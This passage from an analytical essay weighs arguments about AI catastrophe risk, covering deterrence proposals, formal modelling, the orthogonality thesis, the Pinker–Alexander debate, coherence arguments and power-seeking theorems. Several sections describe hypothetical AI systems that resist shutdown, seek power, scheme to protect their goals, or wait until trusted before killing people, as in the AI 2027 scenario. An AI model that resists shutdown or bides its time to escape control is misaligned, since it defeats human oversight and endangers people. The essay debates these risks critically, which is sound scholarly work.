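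The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues has safeguards that von Neumann's idea lacked. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles, and want governments to say in advance what they will respond to, allow inspections and build data centers far from cities. They also worry that officials in a race might recklessly accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control because falling behind seems worse, whereas Compton had refused to accept a risk above three in a million.

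The threat is in one way more credible than nuclear retaliation, because a government can corrupt a rival's training run without bringing about its own destruction. But a dangerous training run is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because from outside it looks much like any other run. Each government would have to decide, probably in secret and on poor evidence, whether a rival had crossed the line, which is the sort of judgment that produced the missile gap. The proposal also depends on keeping destabilizing AI in the hands of what the paper calls "rational actors." The charge of inheriting Cold War mistakes fits well here, because Philip Green's objection to treating governments as rational agents applies to MAIM unchanged. But MAIM is a policy for governments, so the objection doesn't affect the argument about maximizing machines.

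Gunitsky doubts that anyone could deter a misaligned AI itself. Nuclear deterrence works because every country has cities and people to lose, while a misaligned AI has no territory or population to threaten. A threat to switch it off works only if it expects the punishment and values its own survival. MAIM avoids this difficulty by aiming its threats at governments, so it may help prevent a dangerous system from being built but offers little protection once one has escaped human control.

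Nuclear history can also support different policies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of other comparisons. Some people cite it to argue for arms control, while a commission reporting to Congress cited the Manhattan Project in recommending a program for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a program would provoke the attacks it was meant to make unnecessary, since satellites could easily spot the site.

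Even the people who take deterrence as their model disagree about what to protect. In the later Cold War, planners wanted weapons to survive an attack so that striking first would be pointless, but many of them wanted cities to stay exposed so that starting a war would be suicidal. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses followed from this reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centers like the cities and suggest that governments agree not to fortify them. Frelinger and Mueller treat the AI industry more like the weapons and want it to be able to withstand an attack.

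## Judgment in the analysts and in the machines they imagine

Deterrence theory can't settle whether a government's data centers are more like cities or more like missiles. Deciding which comparison fits takes judgment, a sense of what matters in the case at hand. Critics often complain that the argument for AI risk lacks judgment. Some mean that the people making the argument trust formal reasoning over experience, while others mean that the machine those people imagine has no judgment, so it pursues a foolish goal with great skill.

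One complaint could be right and the other wrong. An engineer with little interest in theory might spend years watching programs follow bad instructions literally and conclude that a powerful machine would do the same. A theorist who had never used a computer might deduce from a few axioms that any superintelligence would be wise.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made both complaints. He described discussions of the AI threat as "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology" and other sources of knowledge, and said that they start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the passage with approval. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that AI safety has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. They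 are hardly neutral, since they wrote the essay for the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say that its work will destroy the world.

"Unmoored" is too strong for some of the work Pinker had in mind. MIRI's argument about training draws on evolution, and its argument about future abilities draws on the history of game-playing programs. The disagreement is often about what that experience shows. But a doubtful assumption can go unnoticed at many points in a long formal argument, and RAND once produced an unusually clear example.

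### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND disagreed so strongly about formal reasoning that they built rival war games. The mathematicians built theirs first. One of its main designers was Olaf Helmer, who had earlier asked how a country could have a utility function. As *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes the game, the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, organize sabotage, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons.

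Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply its data, but not to use their intuition once it was running. He said a person playing the game acts as "something like an analogue computer," taking in stimuli and producing strategic decisions. The hope was that fixed rules would let RAND test Cold War strategies much as a laboratory tests materials.

The players went to nuclear war several times. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs on each other among their first moves, and a third player, who controlled an imaginary Middle East, then occupied both. The final session covered about two years of simulated time and ended when atomic war broke out.

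RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues made their own version and defiantly gave it the same name. It relied on the players' knowledge of each country's history, politics and culture, and left them much freer to decide what to do. No player ever used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison recalled that people who had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized, and some found the responsibility exhausting.

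*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that realism made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions, while abstraction let the mathematicians' players use the bomb casually. That is plausible, but the mathematicians' rules suggest another explanation. Their table of damage from hydrogen bomb attacks gave the same figures in all cases at the highest level of attack. At lower levels, an attack destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of its population if the attacker had not yet been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before. Otherwise it destroyed 30% and 15%. So a country that retaliated killed half as many people as one that struck first. Players who noticed this had a reason to strike first, however seriously they took the decision.

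Either explanation supports the social scientists' main criticism, that the mathematicians had hidden judgment in the model instead of removing it. Somebody had judged that retaliation would be half as deadly and put the figure in a table, where it looked like a fact. Paul Kecskemeti, another critic of the game, pointed out that even quantified data "always involve interpretation and hence judgment."

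Helmer replied that he had never aimed for or claimed realism in detail. His colleague Robert Specht saw that a game couldn't be both realistic and easy to repeat, because realism made it too complicated. Without repetition, nobody can tell whether a result came from the situation or from the particular players. The social scientists' players may have shown how real governments would behave, or they may have been a few professionals who didn't want to start a nuclear war in front of their colleagues. The two games are good evidence that formal models contain hidden judgments, but not that judgment predicts better than a model does.

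### Meehl and the experts' record

Psychologists have tested that second question many times in settings where the outcome later becomes known. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting such things as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well in college. In the clinical method, an expert studies the case and forms an opinion, while in the statistical method, a clerk puts a few facts about the person into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two, and in all but one, the formula did at least about as well as the experts.

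Later reviews covered far more studies and reached much the same conclusion. William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, analyzed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. How much experience the experts had made little difference. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview information, which many people would expect to help. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found an advantage of about 13% for statistical methods.

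The gap can be larger in hiring. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared employers who weighed test scores and interview ratings in their heads with formulas that combined the same kinds of information. The employers' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 for the formulas.

Meehl, who practiced as a clinician, did not think people should always obey the formula. He imagined a formula that gave a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on a certain night. If the professor has just broken a leg, anyone sensible will ignore the prediction, because the role of judgment is to recognize when a fact like that matters.

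Experts overrule formulas too often because they see too many broken legs. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 700 cases out of 1,000, and an expert spots a decisive fact in 20 of the remaining cases and corrects the answer. She gets 720 right. But suppose she also overrules the formula in 50 ordinary cases, where it is right 70% of the time. She corrects 15 mistakes and makes 35 new ones, which brings her back to 700. If she overrules it in more cases like these, she does worse than the formula alone.

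These results count against trusting judgment by default, including the judgment of critics who simply feel that an AI catastrophe is far-fetched. They don't support the case for AI risk either. Meehl's formulas worked because researchers had fitted them to many past cases with known outcomes. The argument that an advanced AI would seek resources and resist shutdown is also formal, but it is a deduction from assumptions, with no such record to support it. By Meehl's classification, Yudkowsky and Pinker are both relying on clinical judgment about a kind of case neither has seen before.

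### Recht and the limits of measurement

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht draws a narrower lesson from Meehl in *The Irrational Decision* (2026), a history of what he calls mathematical rationality. The political scientist Henry Farrell, a friend of Recht's, summarizes the book in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, an essay on his blog Programmable Mutter. In Farrell's summary, Recht argues that Meehl's formulas won because the tasks had clearly defined outcomes, good data and comparable past cases. Many decisions have none of these, and they are hard to supply.

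One of Recht's examples, which Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* singles out, is the search for the cheapest diet that would meet an American's nutritional needs. Let x be the amount of each food j, c its price, a the amount of nutrient i in a unit of that food, and b the amount of that nutrient a person needs. The problem is then to

$$\text{minimize } \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} x_j \ge b_i \text{ for every nutrient } i, \quad x_j \ge 0$$

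The answer consisted entirely of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, and cost less than $40 a year at the prices of the time. The arithmetic was fine, but the problem had no term for whether anybody would want to eat the result. An analyst can add a limit on beans, but only after somebody has looked at the menu and seen what is wrong with it.

Recht thinks optimization has its uses, and that each tool has a "sweet spot." Statistics adds nothing when a treatment always works, and helps little when results are too erratic to predict. Machine learning is most useful for problems that have no neat mathematical solution but are regular enough for a program to find an approximate one. Computer chip design turned out to be ideal for optimization. Designers simplified the problem by using standard parts, and an algorithm searched for a good arrangement. The faster chips could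 then run more powerful algorithms.

Society has no standard parts, and people disagree about what it is for. If a town can afford either a playground or a fire station, but not both, parents and business owners may rank them differently, and no calculation can start until somebody decides how much each group's wishes count. In Recht's words, "we can't optimize a trade-off." Some people in the Cold War tradition knew this. Farrell quotes Herbert Simon, who wrote that designers of cities and economies must give up trying to optimize a hypothetical utility function.

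Recht's most original point is about how people compare machines with humans. AI researchers usually share a dataset, agree on a task and score every program on it. But engineers can train a machine to do a task that has a clear score. If people could measure what humans do better, Recht writes, "then we can build machines to outperform people." Benchmarks will therefore tend to show machines overtaking people, even if the machines are making little progress on work that nobody knows how to score.

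This is a fair objection to one of MIRI's arguments. MIRI cites protein structure prediction and the board game Go as evidence that AI will not stop at human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. But Go has an exact rule for who has won, and a laboratory can check the shape of a protein. Both tasks were in the sweet spot, so they are weaker evidence about running a company or planning a conspiracy than MIRI suggests.

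But the objection can't establish a limit on what machines will do. Farrell accepts that nobody can tell in advance where the sweet spot ends, and that the only real test is to build something and see whether it works. Engineers keep extending the sweet spot. Nobody can turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome, as Recht says, but self-driving cars now handle far more situations than they used to.

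A dangerous machine would not have to be good at everything. Its trainers can score whether it broke into a computer or made money, but it is much harder to score whether the money was worth making. If Recht is right about this difference, engineers will find it easier to build skill than good sense, and a machine with great skill and little sense is what people who fear the maximizer worry about.

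### Can a machine be intelligent and have foolish goals?

Many people find the paperclip maximizer hard to take seriously for this reason. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) says that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about our intuitions and fears. A philosophical version of this doubt is that a machine that never questioned such a silly goal would not be truly intelligent.

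In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning," the calculating skill that computers already have, from "judgment," which he defined as deliberation that is committed to the world itself, suits the situation, and takes ethical responsibility for what follows. A reckoning program may classify X-rays better than a doctor, but it doesn't care whether there is a patient. Cantwell Smith thought that both older, rule-based AI and machine learning were forms of reckoning, and that nobody yet knew how to build a machine with judgment.

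He worried that people would give reckoning systems work that requires judgment, and that they would start to expect only reckoning from each other. Farrell describes something like this in poker, where professionals now memorize tables of calculated values to play like the programs.

Cantwell Smith's distinction offers little reassurance about advanced AI. One can agree that a machine without judgment isn't fully intelligent and still fear what it might do, just as one can deny that a chess program understands chess and still lose to it. To make the objection reassuring, a critic has to show that a machine can't acquire dangerous abilities without also acquiring judgment.

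Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon come closer to this in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They take the standard argument to have two premises: that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They think "intelligence" changes meaning between the two. A superintelligent machine would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on whether goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it stays the same, Müller and Cannon argue, at least one premise is false.

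They have in mind the kind of ability a chess player shows when she smells smoke, stops thinking about her next move, and leaves the building. A mind that could only think about winning the game would lack something that makes people so adaptable.

Defenders can answer by using the instrumental meaning throughout, as Bostrom did. The skills he listed seem to be the ones a machine would need to outwit its overseers. The chess player leaves because she would rather live than win. A machine could notice the same smoke, correctly predict that she would want to leave, and keep playing unless the fire threatened its chances of winning. Noticing that the situation has changed is a large part of judgment and is useful for almost any goal, but a machine might do it without caring about the right things, which is another part of judgment.

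Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. The remaining dispute is whether a machine with only instrumental intelligence could become capable enough to escape human control. The answer depends on what such machines turn out to be able to do, so no definition of intelligence can settle it.

### Understanding what people want

A related reply is that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make people happy, and which decides to put electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. The AI may understand that its programmers didn't mean this, he wrote, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote MIRI's *The Problem*, made the same point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but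 doesn't care*.

People often understand a goal without adopting it. A con artist has to understand his victims' wishes very well, and he uses that understanding against them. People can learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children and still use contraception without feeling they have made a mistake.

These examples show that the gap is possible, but not that it will be common in AI. Developers can train a machine to act on what it understands. A machine that understands what people mean is easier to make safe, because this training would be hopeless without that understanding. But training may still produce a machine that follows instructions only when doing so serves another goal.

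A machine may also be safe without good sense about goals. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticizes one of the main arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. An accountant might have no interest in her clients' happiness and still keep honest books. Her reliability on ordinary days is only partial evidence of whether she would do so if a client left her alone with a billion dollars. That question is harder to answer, but it is narrower than the question of whether she is wise.

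### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker made his objection to the imagined machine most clearly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He therefore saw no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want power. He also thought the usual disaster stories contradicted themselves, because the machine in them is intelligent enough to take over the world but fails to understand what its makers meant. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, rather than separate features that engineers might forget to add.

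Pinker's claim about wanting is close to the orthogonality thesis, although he uses it to reassure people. After he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* objected that he had missed instrumental convergence. One quoted his dismissal of the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination." A machine would need no such lust to seek power if power were useful for whatever it did want. His claim about understanding speakers is stronger, because it gives us good reason to doubt any story in which a superintelligence misunderstands its instructions, though not one in which it understands them and doesn't care.

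On September 20, 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool." He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximizer, and gave Alexander four arguments to answer in writing.

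One of Pinker's objections is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, and extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it needs knowledge about the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. Even a machine that reasoned flawlessly about a new drug would have to observe what the drug does to patients.

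Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs nothing so elaborate. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

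He also defends the idea of general intelligence. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. Successive AI models show something similar. Those best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

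Alexander's letter also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 the two men took part in an argument about why GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

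This record is a strong reason to discount confident claims that AI is about to stop improving, and Meehl would have approved of keeping it. It does less to answer Pinker's point about experiment, because proving a theorem doesn't require an experiment. The correlation between the models' skills is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers give each new generation more computing power and data, which would improve many separate skills at once even if nothing connected them.

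Each man's view of judgment partly supports the other's conclusion. If Pinker is right that a mind is a set of mechanisms, good at some problems and bad at others, then a machine could be superb at engineering and hopeless at deciding what is worth building, which makes the paperclip maximizer easier to imagine. If Alexander is right that mental abilities rise together, then a superintelligence should understand human wishes better than any person does, and a catastrophe caused by misunderstanding becomes less likely. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on the difference between understanding what people want and wanting it too. Pinker has to show that developers can make a machine want roughly the right things, or can stop it when it doesn't.

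The machine in Alexander's own scenario is very good at judging a situation but doesn't care about the people in it, so the scenario doesn't involve a misunderstanding. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander coauthored in 2025. A superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved the problem of its goals. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and finally kills almost everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way.

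Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard (Robbins, 2026), Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points." By this account, the two men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but disagree about what kind of thing it is. Alexander thinks that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. Pinker replies that it will still depend on people for its chips and electricity, and that this dependence is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand that control over.

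Pinker's point holds as long as machines depend on people, and it is a good reason not to let machines run chip factories and power stations unsupervised. But a machine able to plan a takeover could also see that it still needed people and wait, as the AI does in *AI 2027*, where it builds the factories before it takes over.

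## Limiting case, idealization or prediction

When critics object that no real machine will be a perfect maximizer, defenders of the optimizer model usually agree and reply that the maximizer is an idealization or a limiting case, like a frictionless plane in physics. That can be a good reply, but idealizations and limiting cases need different evidence, and neither is a prediction.

### What a false model is good for

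An idealization puts something known to be false into a model to make reasoning possible. Consider a block sliding down a ramp that slopes at an angle θ. Its acceleration is

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

where g is 9.8 meters per second squared and μ measures the friction. A student who sets μ to zero on a 30-degree ramp gets 4.9. If the ramp is icy and μ is really 0.05, the true answer is about 4.5, so the student's answer is 9% too high, and putting the friction back corrects it. If the ramp is rough and μ is 0.6, the formula gives a negative number, which means that the block stays where it is. So an idealization needs errors that are small or correctable, and the same false assumption can be harmless on one ramp and ruinous on another. Schelling's rational governments, which he offered as a benchmark, were an idealization in this sense.

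A limiting case is the end point that real systems may approach as some quantity grows. Using one requires evidence that real systems do approach it, and that what is true at the end point is roughly true of systems near it. The second requirement is a problem for Bostrom's AI with 32 paperclips, which keeps inspecting them because another inspection adds 0.0009 to its expected utility and subtracts nothing. If an inspection also subtracted even 0.001, the AI would stop.

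A prediction needs to come true. Until the outcome is known, people can judge it only by the reasons to trust it, such as a record of similar predictions that came true.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of false assumptions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf were deliberately maximizing its sunlight, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will be denser on the sunny side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he could solve the equations for the balls' paths. Friedman thought economists could treat firms as profit maximizers on the same grounds, partly because firms that behave very differently tend to go out of business. The argument that exploitation will make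 AI coherent has much the same structure.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected in 1981 that Friedman had failed to distinguish several kinds of assumption. An economist who ignores taxes might mean that taxes make no noticeable difference, that the theory covers only places without taxes, or that taxes will be added later. Only the last is harmless when taxes turn out to matter. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a road test without looking under the hood. Skipping the inspection would be sensible if the test covered every condition the buyer would drive in, but it never does, and the engine is the best guide to how the car will perform in the others.

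Nobody has tested the utility-maximizer model's predictions about superintelligence, so its users cannot yet invoke Friedman's defense that unrealistic assumptions are acceptable if a model predicts well. They have to examine whether the model's assumptions are true of such a system.

Writers on AI risk have made claims of all these kinds. Omohundro described the limit of self-improvement, which is a limiting case. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky offered expected utility as an "interim answer," which is closer to an idealization. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an earlier page from the online encyclopedia Arbital, is more cautious, warning that coherence "should not be a load bearing premise of a safe development methodology" without further safeguards. But MIRI makes a prediction when it calls extinction the default outcome.

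The argument that connects the model to the prediction has four main steps:

1. Capable AI will pursue goals.
2. It will become coherent, because others can exploit an incoherent agent.
3. Most goals favor gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
4. Training will not reliably give the AI the goals its developers intended.

### Will capable AI pursue goals?

This step is a prediction about what developers will build. A common reason to believe it is that developers make AI by optimization, so it seems natural to expect a system that tries to achieve things.

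But something can be optimized without being an optimizer. Natural selection optimized Friedman's leaves, but if somebody builds a wall beside the tree, the shaded leaves can turn only a little and can't move to the other side. A real sunlight maximizer would try to overcome the wall, and it might also bring down the tree next door. Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew this distinction for AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where they called a system an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything.

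Optimization can produce things that search as well as things that don't, since natural selection also produced people, who do search. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect things that search. *Book Review*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, retells their argument using a taxi. If the taxi were trained to follow one fixed list of turns, it might reach the airport in Toronto but would fail in Los Angeles. A taxi that works anywhere has to build a map of its city and plan a route. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this kind of general skill brings something like wanting with it. The review disagrees, arguing that we can explain why a navigation system finds a way around a closed road, or why a chess program defends its queen, without supposing that either wants anything.

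That is right about the word "wanting," but the argument for catastrophe can do without it. A chess program defends its queen and ignores its power cord because queens are in its model of the world and power cords are not. The worrying system is one that chooses actions by their effects and has a model of the world that includes its own off-switch. (In a note added later, the reviewer partly updated after Anthropic reported that some models' judgments changed with the consequences they expected.)

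Carlsmith takes a simpler reason more seriously, which is that customers will want AI that gets results over months or years, so companies will build it on purpose. But he adds that there is little commercial demand for an AI that cares about all future galaxies. He also adds that an AI might pursue a long-term result only because its current instructions say so, much as a virtuous person might work tirelessly to save children because virtue requires it. Different instructions would then give the AI a different aim.

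There is a good case that companies will build systems that work toward distant results. There is much less reason to expect a system that pursues one fixed goal forever, as the agent in the paperclip story does.

### Will it become coherent?

Here the maximizer is a limiting case, so defenders need evidence that AI systems approach it as they become more capable. Their main evidence is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes it as a situation where an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

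Arbital adds prices to Omohundro's taxi example. Suppose a traveler prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each move to a place she prefers. One lap costs $150 and returns her to where she started. If she starts in Berkeley with $1,000 and never notices the cycle, she spends $900 on six laps and her last $100 on two more rides, ending up broke in San Jose, which she likes less than Berkeley.

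Most travelers would notice the waste. Arbital expects the same of AI, even if it knows no decision theory. The programmers might notice the waste, or the AI might, or training might penalize it. Perfect coherence would still take too much computing. A system might give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem together with a lemma, because thinking about the lemma suggested a proof. So the page claims only that if a large inconsistency is simple enough for humans to predict, the AI can also find and remove it without much computing. If that is right, people shouldn't base their plans on a particular mistake they expect an advanced AI to make.

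#### The missing theorem

Many writers have said that theorems prove an agent will pursue self-defeating strategies unless it acts like a maximizer. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems they cite and concludes that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about self-defeating strategies. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considered the real argument, is about them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

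Completeness is the difficult axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences. She also seems vulnerable to a money pump. Because she has no preference in either trade, she might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

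But her preferences didn't force her to make those swaps. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has already given up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, this policy protects her from every pump of this kind and never makes her act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits another philosopher, Petersen, with a formal version of the same idea. This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that preferences are complete.

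In a reply beneath the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the title. He proved a small theorem that an agent who can't be exploited by a money pump can't have cyclic preferences. Thornley agreed that it was a theorem but pointed out that an agent could satisfy it without being a maximizer. They ended up mostly agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

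Bales finds a clearer gap in the argument for continuity. A planner who would accept no risk of nuclear war, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. Paying may be foolish, but the planner gets some safety for each penny and never suffers a guaranteed loss, so this isn't a money pump.

#### Every behavior maximizes something

Shah had already made a different objection in 2018, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out in two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is directed at a goal. So the fact that a system maximizes a utility function doesn't show that it has goals in the worrying sense.

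Bales shows how easily behavior can be described as maximizing utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. It looks like the victim of a money pump, but it may like bananas best at the first trade, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time. An agent that does nothing is also a perfect maximizer if it assigns a high utility to doing nothing.

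The comment accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that pressure toward coherence is also pressure toward having goals. That seems plausible if training rewards results, because a system that wandered in circles would score badly even if some peculiar utility function described its behavior. But *Absolutist AI* (2023), which proposes AI with absolute prohibitions, points out that the coherence arguments assume rewards depend only on outcomes. If developers also reward a system for how it acts, the pressure may run the other way.

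So coherence alone doesn't make AI dangerous. Somebody has to show separately that the AI cares about outcomes, which brings the argument back to its first step. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for this claim, but that coherence isn't one of them.

#### What coherence costs

Even an agent that cares only about outcomes may lose more by making its preferences coherent than by leaving them incoherent. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that someone discovers the traveler's circular preferences and collects $450 in fares over three laps before she notices. Her expected loss is $9 a year. If finding and removing such inconsistencies would cost $100 a year, she should put up with them. She should fix them if the chance is 50%, because her expected loss is then $225 a year.

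Bales thinks the benefits of satisfying the axioms will often be small. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods in question. Real swindlers rarely use this method, since lying is easier. Many companies let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the cycle that Arrow used at RAND, and they still survive competition. Carlsmith similarly argues that someone who wants to win more in life would usually do better to go to the gym or take a public speaking class than to bring her preferences into line with the axioms.

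Intelligence may also make coherence harder. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do, perhaps because a more sophisticated mind has finer preferences about a more complicated world, so more of them can conflict. None of this shows that AI will be incoherent, but it leaves Bales with the weaker claim that pressure to be competent moves AI somewhat closer to the maximizer, especially in situations that AI meets often or in which someone is likely to exploit it.

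#### Other minds that might be stable

A limiting case also requires that the systems be heading toward that limit. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, suggests in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* that they might be heading toward a different one. She compares the theorems to frictionless planes and suspects that different approximations would yield different ideal minds. Each ideal might be stable for a while, because minds that modeled themselves on it would get better at being like it. Language models that scheme to protect their goals might be approaching what any smart mind would become, or imitating the stories people tell about AI.

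Salamon's most concrete example is an economy, which has no fixed utility function because the people with money and influence keep changing. It also violates the independence axiom. Someone who fears a flood spends money preparing for it, and so has less influence if the flood never comes. The economy's preferences in a dry year therefore depend on whether a flood was possible. Yet economies have become much better at reshaping the world. Salamon calls this only a possible example, since nobody has the mathematics of how an economy protects itself from thieves and armies. She also admits that nobody has the equivalent mathematics for a maximizer whose own parts might acquire new goals.

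*Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further and calls the focus on strongly coherent agents a mistake that set the field back. It notes that no human or animal is strongly coherent and doubts that today's methods will produce an AI that is. There is little evidence that minds approach the perfect maximizer as a limit. But a system can do damage without a utility function, as an economy does when it clears a forest. Salamon herself says that her example offers little comfort, because other stable minds might also kill us.

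### Do most goals favor resources and survival?

This step uses an idealization. The standard argument is about what a perfect maximizer with an arbitrary goal would do. Alexander Turner and colleagues made this precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its utilities for the four outcomes are random, each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, so a maximizer stays on three times out of four. If staying on lets it choose among 99 outcomes, it stays on 99 times out of 100. The result doesn't depend on the goals being random. For any utility function that favors shutdown, most ways of shuffling its numbers among the outcomes produce one that favors staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for a broad class of environments.

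The proof is sound, so the dispute is about how much error comes from applying it to real AI. Training doesn't pick utility functions at random. Developers who train an AI to accept shutdown are aiming for one of the rare functions that favor accepting it, and the rarity of those functions doesn't show that the developers will fail. The theorem is also about perfect maximizers, and Turner has since warned against treating it as a forecast about trained systems.

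David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems don't establish that AI would try to disempower humanity, since keeping some options open falls far short of taking away everyone else's. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and looks for tendencies in its choices. He finds that the agent leans toward leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and having more choices later. But he finds no general tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

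Christian Tarsney is a little more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because it is often unclear which option gives an agent more power. A laboratory is worth more than a newspaper to someone who wants to cure a disease, but less to someone who wants to win an election. The claim predicts more about an agent with a real chance of absolute power, since that would include both the laboratory and the newspaper. So the idealization works better for an AI that is already close to dominating everyone than for the weaker systems that would come before it.

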